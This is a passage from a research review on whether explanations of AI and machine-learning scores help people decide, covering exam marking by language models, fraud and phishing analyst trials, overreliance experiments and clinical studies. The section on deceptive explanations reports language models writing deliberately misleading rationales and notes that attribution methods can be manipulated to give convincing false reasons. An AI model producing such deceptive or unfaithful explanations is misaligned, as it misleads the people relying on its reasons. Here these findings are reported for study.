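*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between human marks and those of four language models on 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems. Each model received the problem, a reference solution with a marking scheme and the student's answer, and had to analyse the steps before giving a mark. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, differed from the expert by at least two points on 26% of answers, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.2, on 49%. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, 82% of the marks matched the first expert's and none differed by two points or more.

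In one case, a student had to simplify a trigonometric function, find its period and prove an inequality. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, and did the rest of the problem with the wrong function. Gemini 3 Pro called this a "major error" but gave the answer 11 out of 14, while the expert gave it 2. In another case, a student checked only the first few terms of a sequence instead of proving the general rule, and then left out a term when summing the sequence. Gemini identified both errors but gave the answer 10 out of 14, while the expert gave it 5.

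These critiques may still be faithful. In the first case, Gemini wrote that it had given full credit for some independent calculations and partial credit for later steps that were reasonable apart from the initial error, a policy that leads to a high mark. The expert followed a stricter policy and gave no credit for work after the mistake. A teacher reading the critique could see the difference and correct the mark, which would be much harder if the critique had praised the algebra.

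A counterfactual test can show how much the error lowered the mark, which the critique alone cannot. The teacher could correct the faulty line, adjust the later steps to match and ask for a new mark. If the mark stayed at 11, the "major error" would have had no effect on it. A rise to 14 would mean the error had lowered the mark by three points, which the teacher could compare with the marking scheme.

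In a third case, Gemini gave credit for work that the student had not done. A geometry answer reached the correct area but skipped several required steps, including the algebra that gave the side lengths. Gemini's critique included the missing algebra as a gap but treated it as implied by the student's reference to the law of cosines. Gemini gave full marks, while the expert gave 9 out of 14. The critique contains a guess about the student, which a reader can check only by going back to the script.

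Mao and colleagues reviewed the 64 answers on which Gemini and the expert differed by at least two points. They attributed 26 to disagreement over how heavily to penalise an error, 20 to gaps in logic that the expert penalised more severely, and 18 to skipped steps or unusual presentation. Asking Gemini to verify its work increased the share of marks that were at least two points off the expert's from 28.7% to 34.8%. Seeing two marked answers to the same problem should have shown the models how heavily to penalise such errors, but Gemini and Qwen 3.5 Plus still matched the expert's exact mark less than 40% of the time.

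A check only for good reasons would miss this problem. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), for example, describes such a check for judges that choose between two answers. When the judge has chosen correctly, another language model decides whether the rationale identifies a specific strength or weakness, and rejects general statements such as "Answer A is better". Gemini's comment on the trigonometry would probably pass a similar test for marks, because the error was real and specific. But the test would not show whether the error had affected the mark.

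A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the kind of text used to test it. Mao and colleagues had language models write another 224 answers to the same problems, and experts marked them in the same way. Gemini's marks were off by at least two points for only 12.8% of these answers, less than half the rate for real students. A school that tested its marking system on machine-written answers would probably underestimate how often the system misjudges its own students.

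## Trials with professional fraud analysts

An explanation can pass every test described so far and still not help the person who reads it. Few researchers have tested whether explanations help by giving professionals real cases, showing explanations with only some of them, and comparing the decisions. Two trials on payment fraud used the same three analysts and orders from the same merchant, but reached different conclusions.

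The merchant, a large unnamed online retailer, uses a random forest to give each order a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. It automatically approves orders that score below 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejects those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the orders in between, along with some outside that range that the merchant's rules flag. For each order, they can see the items, the billing and shipping addresses, the buyer's device and location, and the history of the card or account.

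### An apparent benefit from explanations

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave analysts information in three stages. The analysts first saw only the order, then its score as well, and finally also the six features with the largest attributions. The attributions came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows an order down each decision tree and credits each feature with the changes in the prediction along the way. Features that raised the score were red, and those that lowered it were green.

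The analysts judged 62.0% of orders correctly without the score and 51.0% with it. With explanations, accuracy was between 56.5% and 59.7%, so explanations seemed to recover at least half of the lost accuracy, but the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. The first two stages had 200 orders each, and each attribution method had 300.

The sample was also unrealistic because Jesus and colleagues had rebalanced it so that half the orders were fraudulent, while the true share in the review band is about 15%. Approving every order would therefore have been 50% accurate. The analysts approved most orders, as they presumably would at work, and caught only 25% to 36% of the frauds.

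The three methods often gave different reasons for the same score. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their listed features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 24%. LIME listed the same feature in 90% of its explanations, and the analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster.

### The same analysts under realistic conditions

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) ran a second trial, reported in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, with orders that the analysts had not seen. They wrongly describe the accuracy gain in the first trial as statistically significant, but their own design is much better. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, used 500 orders in each of seven arms, and let analysts escalate a doubtful order to a senior colleague, as they can at work.

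Two arms used placebo explanations. One listed six features picked at random from the model's inputs. The other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or whether the price contained a 4, and randomly marked each as raising or lowering the score. If analysts had done better with SHAP than with the score alone, but just as well with a placebo, the benefit would have come from having something extra to read, which might make people more careful, and not from the attributions.

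Accuracy treats every order and every mistake as equally important, so the researchers used *percent dollar regret* (PDR) as their main measure. This is the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions:

PDR = Σ vᵢ × [(β + δλ) × Bᵢ + α × Mᵢ] / Σ vᵢ × (1 + λ) × Lᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value of order i. Bᵢ is 1 if the analyst blocked a legitimate order, Mᵢ is 1 if the analyst approved a fraudulent one, and Lᵢ is 1 if the order was legitimate. Bᵢ, Mᵢ and Lᵢ are 0 otherwise.

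The researchers chose the other values after analysing the merchant's data and talking to the analysts. They assumed that a customer's future business is worth three times the current order (λ = 3), and that a blocked customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase (β = 0.5) and a 10% chance of never coming back (δ = 0.1). They set the cost of approving a fraudulent order at three times its value (α = 3), partly because lax checks attract more fraud. Blocking a legitimate order therefore costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value, and the possible revenue from a legitimate order is four times its value.

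Suppose an analyst reviews four orders of $100 each, one of which is fraudulent. Her accuracy is 75% if she catches the fraud but blocks one legitimate order, and also 75% if she approves all four. The merchant loses $80 of a possible $1,200 in the first case, a regret of 6.7%, and $300 in the second, a regret of 25%.

The table shows the results of the trial. The researchers assumed that senior colleagues always decide correctly and counted ten extra minutes for each escalated order.

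| Information shown with the order | Percent dollar regret | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders blocked | Orders escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
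| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

The accuracy column is a poor guide to how useful the analysts were. Approving every order would have been about 85% accurate, better than any arm. But if fraudulent and legitimate orders were worth about the same on average, its regret would have been about 13%, worse than any arm.

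Showing the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, both by statistically significant margins. Regret hardly changed because the analysts caught about the same share of frauds. They blocked fewer legitimate orders, but that mistake costs less. Escalations fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, which at ten minutes each accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

Explanations did not significantly change regret or accuracy compared with the score alone. Analysts took 16 seconds longer per order with SHAP and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter. They took 6 seconds longer with LIME, but that difference could be due to chance. They also caught a smaller share of the frauds with each method, about 39% compared with 49% with the score alone, but each arm had only about 75 frauds, and the difference was not significant.

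Yet the analysts became more confident. They said they were sure of their decision for 12% of orders without the score, 24% with it, and 27% to 36% with explanations, although the increase with SHAP was not statistically significant. They also rated the available information more highly, so a company that only asked its analysts whether explanations helped would probably have kept the explanations.

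Regret with the placebo explanations was about the same as with the score alone, and not measurably higher than with the real ones. The analysts could still tell the placebos from real explanations. With the placebos, their confidence fell back to about its level with the score alone, and they rated the information as worse than when they had seen no score, although they still had the same order data.

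Irrelevant details may have made analysts somewhat worse at detecting fraud. Analysts who saw them caught 29.9% of frauds, while those who saw only the score caught 49.3%. That gap is larger than chance would usually produce between two arms of this size, though it is only one of many possible comparisons. Amarasinghe and colleagues treat the two arms' results as similar.

### How far the result reaches

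The trial found no evidence that explanations improve these decisions, but it did not show that they don't. Regret depends heavily on a few expensive mistakes, so it varies a lot by chance. Regret was 2.7 percentage points higher with LIME than with the score alone, and this difference was not statistically significant. The trial could therefore probably have missed a benefit of the same size, which would have cut regret by nearly a third. The result does not depend much on the assumed costs, since Amarasinghe and colleagues tried many other values and found no significant differences in regret with any of them.

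The sample also included only three analysts, who were all that were available for this work. The main findings held when the researchers adjusted for differences between them, but results from three experienced analysts can't show whether explanations would help beginners or analysts at another company.

The arms ran in a fixed order, so some of the improvement with the score may have come from practice. Practice cannot explain why the explanations slowed the analysts down, because those arms came later and should have benefited from it too. SHAP was the first explanation arm and the placebos were the last. Analysts decided faster with random features than with SHAP. Their lower number of escalations explains this better than the researchers' suggestion that they had learned to ignore explanations by then. Without the ten minutes for each escalation, the average is about 48 seconds with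 SHAP and 49 with random features, so the analysts were not reviewing orders any faster.

The trial tested only one explanation format, a coloured list of six features beside the complete order. Counterfactuals, readable models and narratives might do better. The trial also used only middling scores, where the model is least certain and its explanations may be least useful. The analysts had only a short time with each method and, unlike at work, received no feedback on their mistakes, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was worth following.

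The researchers did not measure other uses of explanations. A record of the reasons might help a manager audit decisions, a customer appeal against one, or a developer find a fault in the model. None of these uses would affect the regret or the time per order. They also did not check whether the attributions were faithful. The methods often listed different features, so some of the lists may have been misleading.

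### What the analysts said would help

In interviews after the trial, the analysts said that the explanations drew their attention to parts of the order, but each analyst used the explanations differently. One stopped reading explanations that didn't make sense and worked faster as a result. Another read them carefully and double-checked them, but expected to get faster after learning to trust them. At least some analysts checked the listed values more thoroughly than they might have at work, which may account for part of the delay.

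The analysts wanted explanations they could easily check against the rest of the order, and wanted to know whether the reasons matched past decisions by themselves or their team. They also suggested showing how accurate similar explanations had been before. One asked for all the important information in a single window, to avoid scrolling. This would use attributions to determine the layout of the page instead of adding another box to it. The researchers did not test any of these ideas.

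### Later trials with people who review alerts

Trials with professional analysts remain rare in fraud, money laundering and security. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) note in *ContextBuddy* that expert analysts are difficult to recruit, and they tested their tool for investigating alerts on 13 non-experts. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) uses automated measures, such as how often a rationale for a money-laundering alert gives an amount that contradicts the evidence. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) involved no analysts and warns that whether its proposals improve decisions "must itself be tested".

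*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the largest recent trial with professionals. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the AI agent tested in the trial. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. The trial randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups, and each analyst classified 25 emails. The first group worked without the agent. The second saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a written rationale. The third saw the emails in the agent's order, with those it had classified as malicious first, but did not know that an AI was involved.

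The agent had classified every email in the pool correctly, so Bono created mistakes by changing some verdicts. To make a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 look safe, for example, he attached the agent's rationale for a harmless Microsoft 365 email. Analysts who saw such a false verdict and rationale missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working without the agent. Falsely labeling a harmless email as malicious made no significant difference. The analysts seem to have checked malicious verdicts more carefully than safe ones.

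The verdicts also reduced false alarms. When the agent correctly cleared an email, 86% of the analysts who saw its verdict recognised the email as harmless, compared with 65% of those who did not see it. Bono had told the first group that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts are correct. At that rate, showing analysts the verdicts on 100 cleared emails would prevent about 20 false alarms and cause between one and two extra missed attacks. Showing the verdicts is therefore worthwhile only if a missed attack does less than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm.

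Bono recommends that the agent close the emails it considers harmless, since analysts mostly agree with it. However, analysts who saw the agent wrongly call an attack harmless still caught 54% of those attacks, and every one would get through if nobody looked. Analysts could instead check a sample of the cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdict.

When the agent closed those emails, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. Most of that gain came from the shorter queue, and only 13% to 22% came from seeing the verdicts and rationales. The analysts always received the two together, so the trial cannot show whether the rationales made the false reassurances more convincing than they would have been with verdicts alone.

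A much smaller study had more favourable results for explanations. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts, with an AI recommendation for every alert. Accuracy was 65% with only the AI's confidence displayed, 71% with a short written rationale, 78% with counterfactuals, and 82% with a confidence display that users could expand to read a rationale. Counterfactuals took the longest and required the most effort.

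Rajhans does not report how often the AI was wrong. If most of its recommendations were right, an explanation could have raised accuracy just by persuading people to accept them. Rajhans did find that beginners tended to trust written rationales too readily. The trial had no condition without AI, so it does not show how the professionals would have done on their own. Each person also saw only four alerts with each kind of explanation.

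Studies of live use are more realistic but harder to interpret. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that investigates security alerts at a large university and drafts a report on each. Over four months, analysts reused its output in more than 90% of the cases where they used the assistant. Two of the researchers had worked there as analysts, and they concluded that the biggest influence on adoption was how easily people could verify the output. The assistant presents evidence in the same form as a manual report, and the researchers later added screenshots of its searches. This fits what the fraud analysts asked for. But analysts chose when to use the assistant, the study had no control group, and reusing a report does not show that it was correct.

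*AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Bagashvili, 2025) compared AI-assisted and manual work by 52 employees of a Georgian bank. Their tasks were mostly document work, such as analysing contracts and tracing who owns a company, so the study provides little evidence about scores and their explanations.

The closest case to a trial of narratives is the money-mule system described earlier, which OCBC, a bank in Singapore, used for a month with three full-time analysts. According to *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, the analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts as money mules, up from 61% under the old rules, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. The bank had first shown the analysts charts of SHAP attributions, which they found slow to interpret. They said the narratives made it easier to judge whether an alert was plausible and alerted them to warning signs they did not usually monitor.

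The bank introduced a new scoring model at the same time as the narratives, so the higher confirmation rate is not evidence that the narratives helped. The people who confirmed the alerts had also read the narratives, so a persuasive but wrong narrative could have raised the rate by itself. When the bank tested three language models on 20 alerts, their most common errors included exaggerating SHAP values, sometimes tenfold. The model it chose made fewer factual errors than the others, but its average rating for factual accuracy was still only 4.2 out of 5.

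No published trial appears to have randomly assigned professional fraud or money-laundering analysts to see the same scores with or without generated narratives. A bank that already shows its analysts both could run such a trial by hiding the narrative for a random half of its alerts. It would also need a second team to decide which customers were money mules, without seeing the narratives or the first team's decisions.

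## Experiments on reliance and misleading explanations

Unlike the trials with fraud and security analysts, most experiments on how explanations affect decisions recruit members of the public online, or clinicians who judge written cases. The researchers know which of the system's answers are wrong, so they can measure overreliance directly.

### How researchers measure overreliance

The basic method is to record how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice, with and without an explanation. How often they follow incorrect advice is the measure of overreliance. Suppose people choose between two answers and the system is right in a share a of cases. If they follow correct advice at rate c and incorrect advice at rate w, their accuracy is

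accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − w).

If a system is right 80% of the time, and people without an explanation follow 70% of its correct advice and 40% of its incorrect advice, they make the right decision in 68% of cases. If an explanation raises the two rates to 80% and 50%, accuracy rises to 74%. The gain comes only from people agreeing with the system 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. On a group of unusual cases where the system is right only 40% of the time, the same change would lower accuracy from 64% to 62%. Better judgement would widen the gap between the two rates, for example to 75% and 35%.

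When people follow less of both the correct and the incorrect advice, their judgement has not improved either. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe an earlier experiment that pushed people to think harder, for instance by making them wait for the AI's explanation. Participants followed less of the incorrect advice, but also less of the correct advice.

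Many experiments do not separate the two rates. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and found 22. Only 13 measured overreliance specifically, and 20 tested people without relevant expertise. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed participants only correct advice, so they could not over-rely on it, and anything that made them more likely to accept advice would have raised accuracy.

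In a stricter method, people give their own answer before they see the advice. Researchers then measure how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right keep their answer when the advice is incorrect. This leaves out cases where the person and the system already agreed. But committing to an answer first may make people more resistant to bad advice than they would be at work.

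### Written explanations and lay decisions

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70% of cases. A quarter saw nothing else, and the rest also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers call these explanations narratives, but they are self-explanations, because GPT-4o made the prediction and then explained it.

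Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03). The increase was smaller and not significant with the persuasive style, and smaller still with the extreme style, perhaps because people found the extreme style unconvincing.

Reliance rose and accuracy did not, which is unsurprising. If a system is right 70% of the time, a five-point rise in reliance on both its correct and its incorrect predictions adds only two points to accuracy, which an experiment of this size would probably not detect. Marusich and colleagues also examined the two rates separately and found that reliance on incorrect predictions had risen as much as reliance on correct ones, and in some cases more.

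Other results suggested that persuasion did harm. People took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations. About 23% of those who saw either persuasive style were more accurate than the AI, compared with 30% of those who saw only the prediction and 31% of those who saw a neutral explanation. These analyses were exploratory, and the last difference was not statistically significant.

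*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) seems more favourable. The researchers asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right exactly 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw written explanations. Independently, half saw two further verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based only on the photographs and one only on the car's specifications.

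| Shown to participants | Followed correct advice | Followed incorrect advice | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all explained | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, and accuracy rose from 62.5% to 65.4%. The result was significant on the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025), but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.33, so the true effect could be close to zero.

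The gain is also weak evidence of better judgement. With explanations, people followed 4.7 points more of the correct advice and 2.3 points more of the incorrect advice, and the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance. Participants who accepted every verdict would have been right 75% of the time, so almost anything that made people agree more would have made them right more often. Mishra and colleagues warn against reading the result as a sign that explanations helped people spot bad advice.

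Showing people the separate verdicts increased overreliance. People who saw them followed 64% of the incorrect advice, compared with 58% for people who did not. Seeing the verdicts made no difference for cars where the two conflicted, but where they agreed, people followed 75% of the incorrect advice, up from 62.5%. People seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and the AI was right equally often whether they agreed or not.

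The two experiments therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. In both, explanations made people agree with the AI more often, but neither provides good evidence that people became better at telling when it was wrong. Mishra and colleagues compared 120 people with explanations to 120 without, while Marusich and colleagues had 80 in each condition and could easily have missed a three-point gain. The AI was also slightly more accurate in the car study, so agreeing with it more often would improve people's accuracy more. Feedback may matter too, because Marusich and colleagues told people after each decision whether they had been right, so participants could learn how far to trust the AI without any explanation.

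### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect professionals from a model with a known fault in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in *JAMA*. In the experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two patients without AI, then three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the model.

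One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. In a case shown in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmap highlights signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway.

Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. This last difference, about two points, was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may therefore have prevented a good part of the loss in accuracy or added to it, but they did not prevent all of it. Most of the loss came from diagnosing conditions that patients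 did not have.

These explanations correctly showed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the fault obvious on purpose and expected clinicians to notice it. A faithful explanation can help people catch a wrong score, but this study shows that trained professionals often miss the error anyway. Some may not have known what a heatmap means, and each clinician saw a biased model's output for only three patients, which left little time to learn that something was wrong.

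### Later clinical experiments

Heatmaps have also added little to models that work well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% accurate with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

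Written explanations have had better results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its step-by-step reasoning towards a diagnosis, or its list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each. The group with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

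Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes, but their figures on incorrect diagnoses do not support this well. Radiologists followed 30% of the incorrect diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 25% or 31% without it, depending on whether the short accompanying text was sound. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases versus 75%), which accounts for some of the gain. An analysis that adjusted for this still showed an advantage for the reasoning, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Overreliance was worst with the list of five, where radiologists adopted the first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases in which it was wrong.

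When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, radiologists in the same study followed it 91% of the time if the step-by-step reasoning was sound and 94% of the time if it contained errors. They may have recognised the right diagnosis themselves and ignored the text, but the results show no sign that errors in the reasoning prompted a second look. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues with a similar result. Explanations made physicians agree more with the suggested diagnoses, although a fair number of the explanations contained errors.

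Citing sources can have the same effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer and the passages it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also rated whether each passage supported the model's answer, and the table shows how their later decisions varied with that rating.

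| Situation | Physician saw support in a passage | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the model's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

Physicians who thought a passage supported a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one. But the second row is based on only 48 decisions, and the ratings were not randomly assigned. Physicians already persuaded by the model would probably see support in a passage that was merely about the right disease. Chanda and colleagues recommend an experiment that varies answer correctness and citation quality separately, which would show whether the citations cause the harm.

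Some clinical studies report that explanations help people resist bad advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 57 studies, including one in which clinicians received both correct and incorrect recommendations and performed better overall with explanations. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, some people who had misread a radiology report and then received a wrong AI prediction reached the right answer after seeing the explanation for that prediction, so a bad explanation can evidently make people reconsider, though it often doesn't.

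### Deceptive explanations and overestimated accuracy

The explanations in most of these experiments were not written to mislead, but Danry and colleagues (2025) tested deliberately deceptive ones written by language models. These changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest explanations did. Marusich and colleagues add that such explanations can also be more persuasive than no explanation.

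This difference may arise partly because an honest explanation can't change the mind of someone who already believes a true headline, while a deceptive one can. The finding still suggests that false reasons may not sound false. An unfaithful explanation, which is false about the model rather than the world, should be even harder to detect than these were, because a reader can look up a news story but usually can't look inside a scoring model. Someone who manipulates the attribution method can even produce a false reason that matches every number the reader sees.

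An explanation can also mislead without containing a false statement, by making the system seem more reliable than it is. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence, and found that people who received explanations tended to overestimate its accuracy. When a system displays a score and a reason together, a fraud analyst who reads a fluent explanation for a payment scored 0.6 may treat the payment as almost certainly fraudulent, even if the score is well calibrated.

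### Explanations compared with evidence

A system can show people the material behind its answer instead of a reason. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict of true or false, a certainty percentage and two documents that people could open. The verdict was wrong for half the claims. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI's certainty was high or low. People could use the verdict or ask for more research.

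Without an explanation, people used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. They used 76% and 39% with the explanation of the verdict, and 71% and 32% with the explanation of uncertainty. None of these differences was significant. Both rates were higher with the explanation of the verdict and lower with the explanation of uncertainty, so even if the differences are real, they are mostly changes in people's willingness to agree.

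Participants who saw explanations opened all the documents less often, averaging 55% to 57% of claims across the groups, compared with 83% for those without an explanation. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanation often gave people enough to decide. Relying on it saved effort and did no measurable harm in this experiment, but would be risky wherever explanations misreport the evidence. Some participants caught errors by comparing the explanation with the documents, but people who don't open the documents can't make that check.

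Everyone had the documents, so the experiment cannot measure how much the evidence improved decisions, but people did value it. They said they had used it in 68% of decisions, more than any other source of information. They also tried to guess how trustworthy the unnamed sources were, and some took statistics as a good sign.

The certainty percentage also influenced people, who used 63% of high-certainty verdicts and 47% of low-certainty ones. The researchers had chosen the claims so that certainty was unrelated to correctness, which people had no way of knowing. As with the agreeing verdicts on used cars, people responded to a cue that looked informative. An organisation that displays a probability should therefore check that it is well calibrated before deciding how to explain it.

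### Why readers' preferences do not show faithfulness

Martens and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn SHAP attributions and counterfactual explanations into narratives. According to Marusich and colleagues, members of the public found the narratives more convincing than the originals in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for counterfactuals. The narratives also helped people answer questions about the model's reasoning, but they did not affect whether people's own decisions matched the model's.

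None of this shows that a narrative is faithful, because readers, like the experts in Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, can judge only whether it is plausible. Audits have found that some narrating models replace a surprising attribution with the one everyone expects. When that happens, readers will probably find the false version more convincing, so asking them which version they prefer would favor the false one.

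People's preferences among explanations are also a poor guide to which ones improve their decisions. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study rated all three formats as about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed. In the fact-checking experiment, people rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, but their decisions did not detectably change. In the earlier experiment that made people think harder, participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Fraud analysts rated real explanations above placebos but did not make measurably better decisions with them.

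### When explanations make checking cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people do not overrely on AI by nature. They decide, often without noticing, whether checking is worth the effort. In a simple version of this account, suppose the AI is wrong with probability q, the right answer is worth B, and checking costs k in time and effort and always reveals the right answer. Checking is then worthwhile when

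q × B > k.

If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking its answer is worth up to 10 cents of effort. An explanation reduces overreliance if it brings the effort of checking below that limit. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, as in many earlier experiments, it should make no difference to overreliance.

They tested this with mazes, in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to pick the real exit out of four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a line showing the AI's route, and whenever the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit. The line made no difference in the small mazes, as the researchers had predicted, because those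 are easy to solve unaided. It also made no difference in the medium mazes, where they had expected a benefit.

In the other studies, overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, such as a highlighted route instead of a written list of turns, and it also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

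This is good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but most scored decisions, unlike the maze, don't let people verify the AI's answer from its explanation. A line through a wall proves that the AI's route is wrong, and an unbroken line to the exit proves that it is right. A self-explanation that a student will pass because she studies ten hours a week is quick to read, but people can confirm the ten hours from the table and still not know whether she will pass. The account therefore fits the weak results for income, grades and car prices if k is the effort of checking the answer, not the effort of reading the explanation.

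The fact-checking study partly fits the account. About two thirds of its participants opened every document for every claim, whereas in earlier studies people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Putting the evidence one click away presumably helped, though a task about checking claims also encourages people to open documents. But people opened fewer documents when they had an explanation to read instead. The account doesn't predict whether people will use an explanation as an easy way to check an answer or as an excuse not to check it.

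The biased X-ray models are the hardest case for this account. A clinician can see in a second that a heatmap lies outside the lungs, and the stakes in medicine are high, although the clinicians in this study saw the patients only on a screen. Yet the heatmaps did not restore the clinicians' accuracy. One possible reason is that the heatmaps exposed a fault in the model without showing what was wrong with the patient, so a clinician who noticed the fault still had to make the diagnosis unaided. Another is that the clinicians did not understand what they were seeing, in which case the check was not easy for them.

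A lender or fraud team can apply the account by giving reasons that bear on the outcome and that staff can verify in the records. "The payment came from a new country" is easier to verify than "location contributed +0.4", because an analyst can find out whether the customer has moved. But a reason that is easy to verify is useful only if it is also faithful, and Phi-2's narrative about the $92,000 loan was not faithful.

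## Explanations in deployed systems and the law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns someone down to give the main reasons, usually in a letter called an *adverse-action notice*. This requirement long predates the use of SHAP values to explain credit models.

Many automated decisions fall outside this duty. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* defines adverse action as refusing credit, closing an account, worsening its terms or refusing a higher limit. The definition generally excludes refusing a single payment at the point of sale. If a fraud model stops a customer's legitimate card payment, the customer therefore usually has no right to a reason under these rules.

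### How lenders choose the reasons

The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, explained in a letter to a congressional committee that lenders cannot simply give an applicant's failure to reach the qualifying score as the reason for a decision. They must name the principal factors they actually considered or scored.

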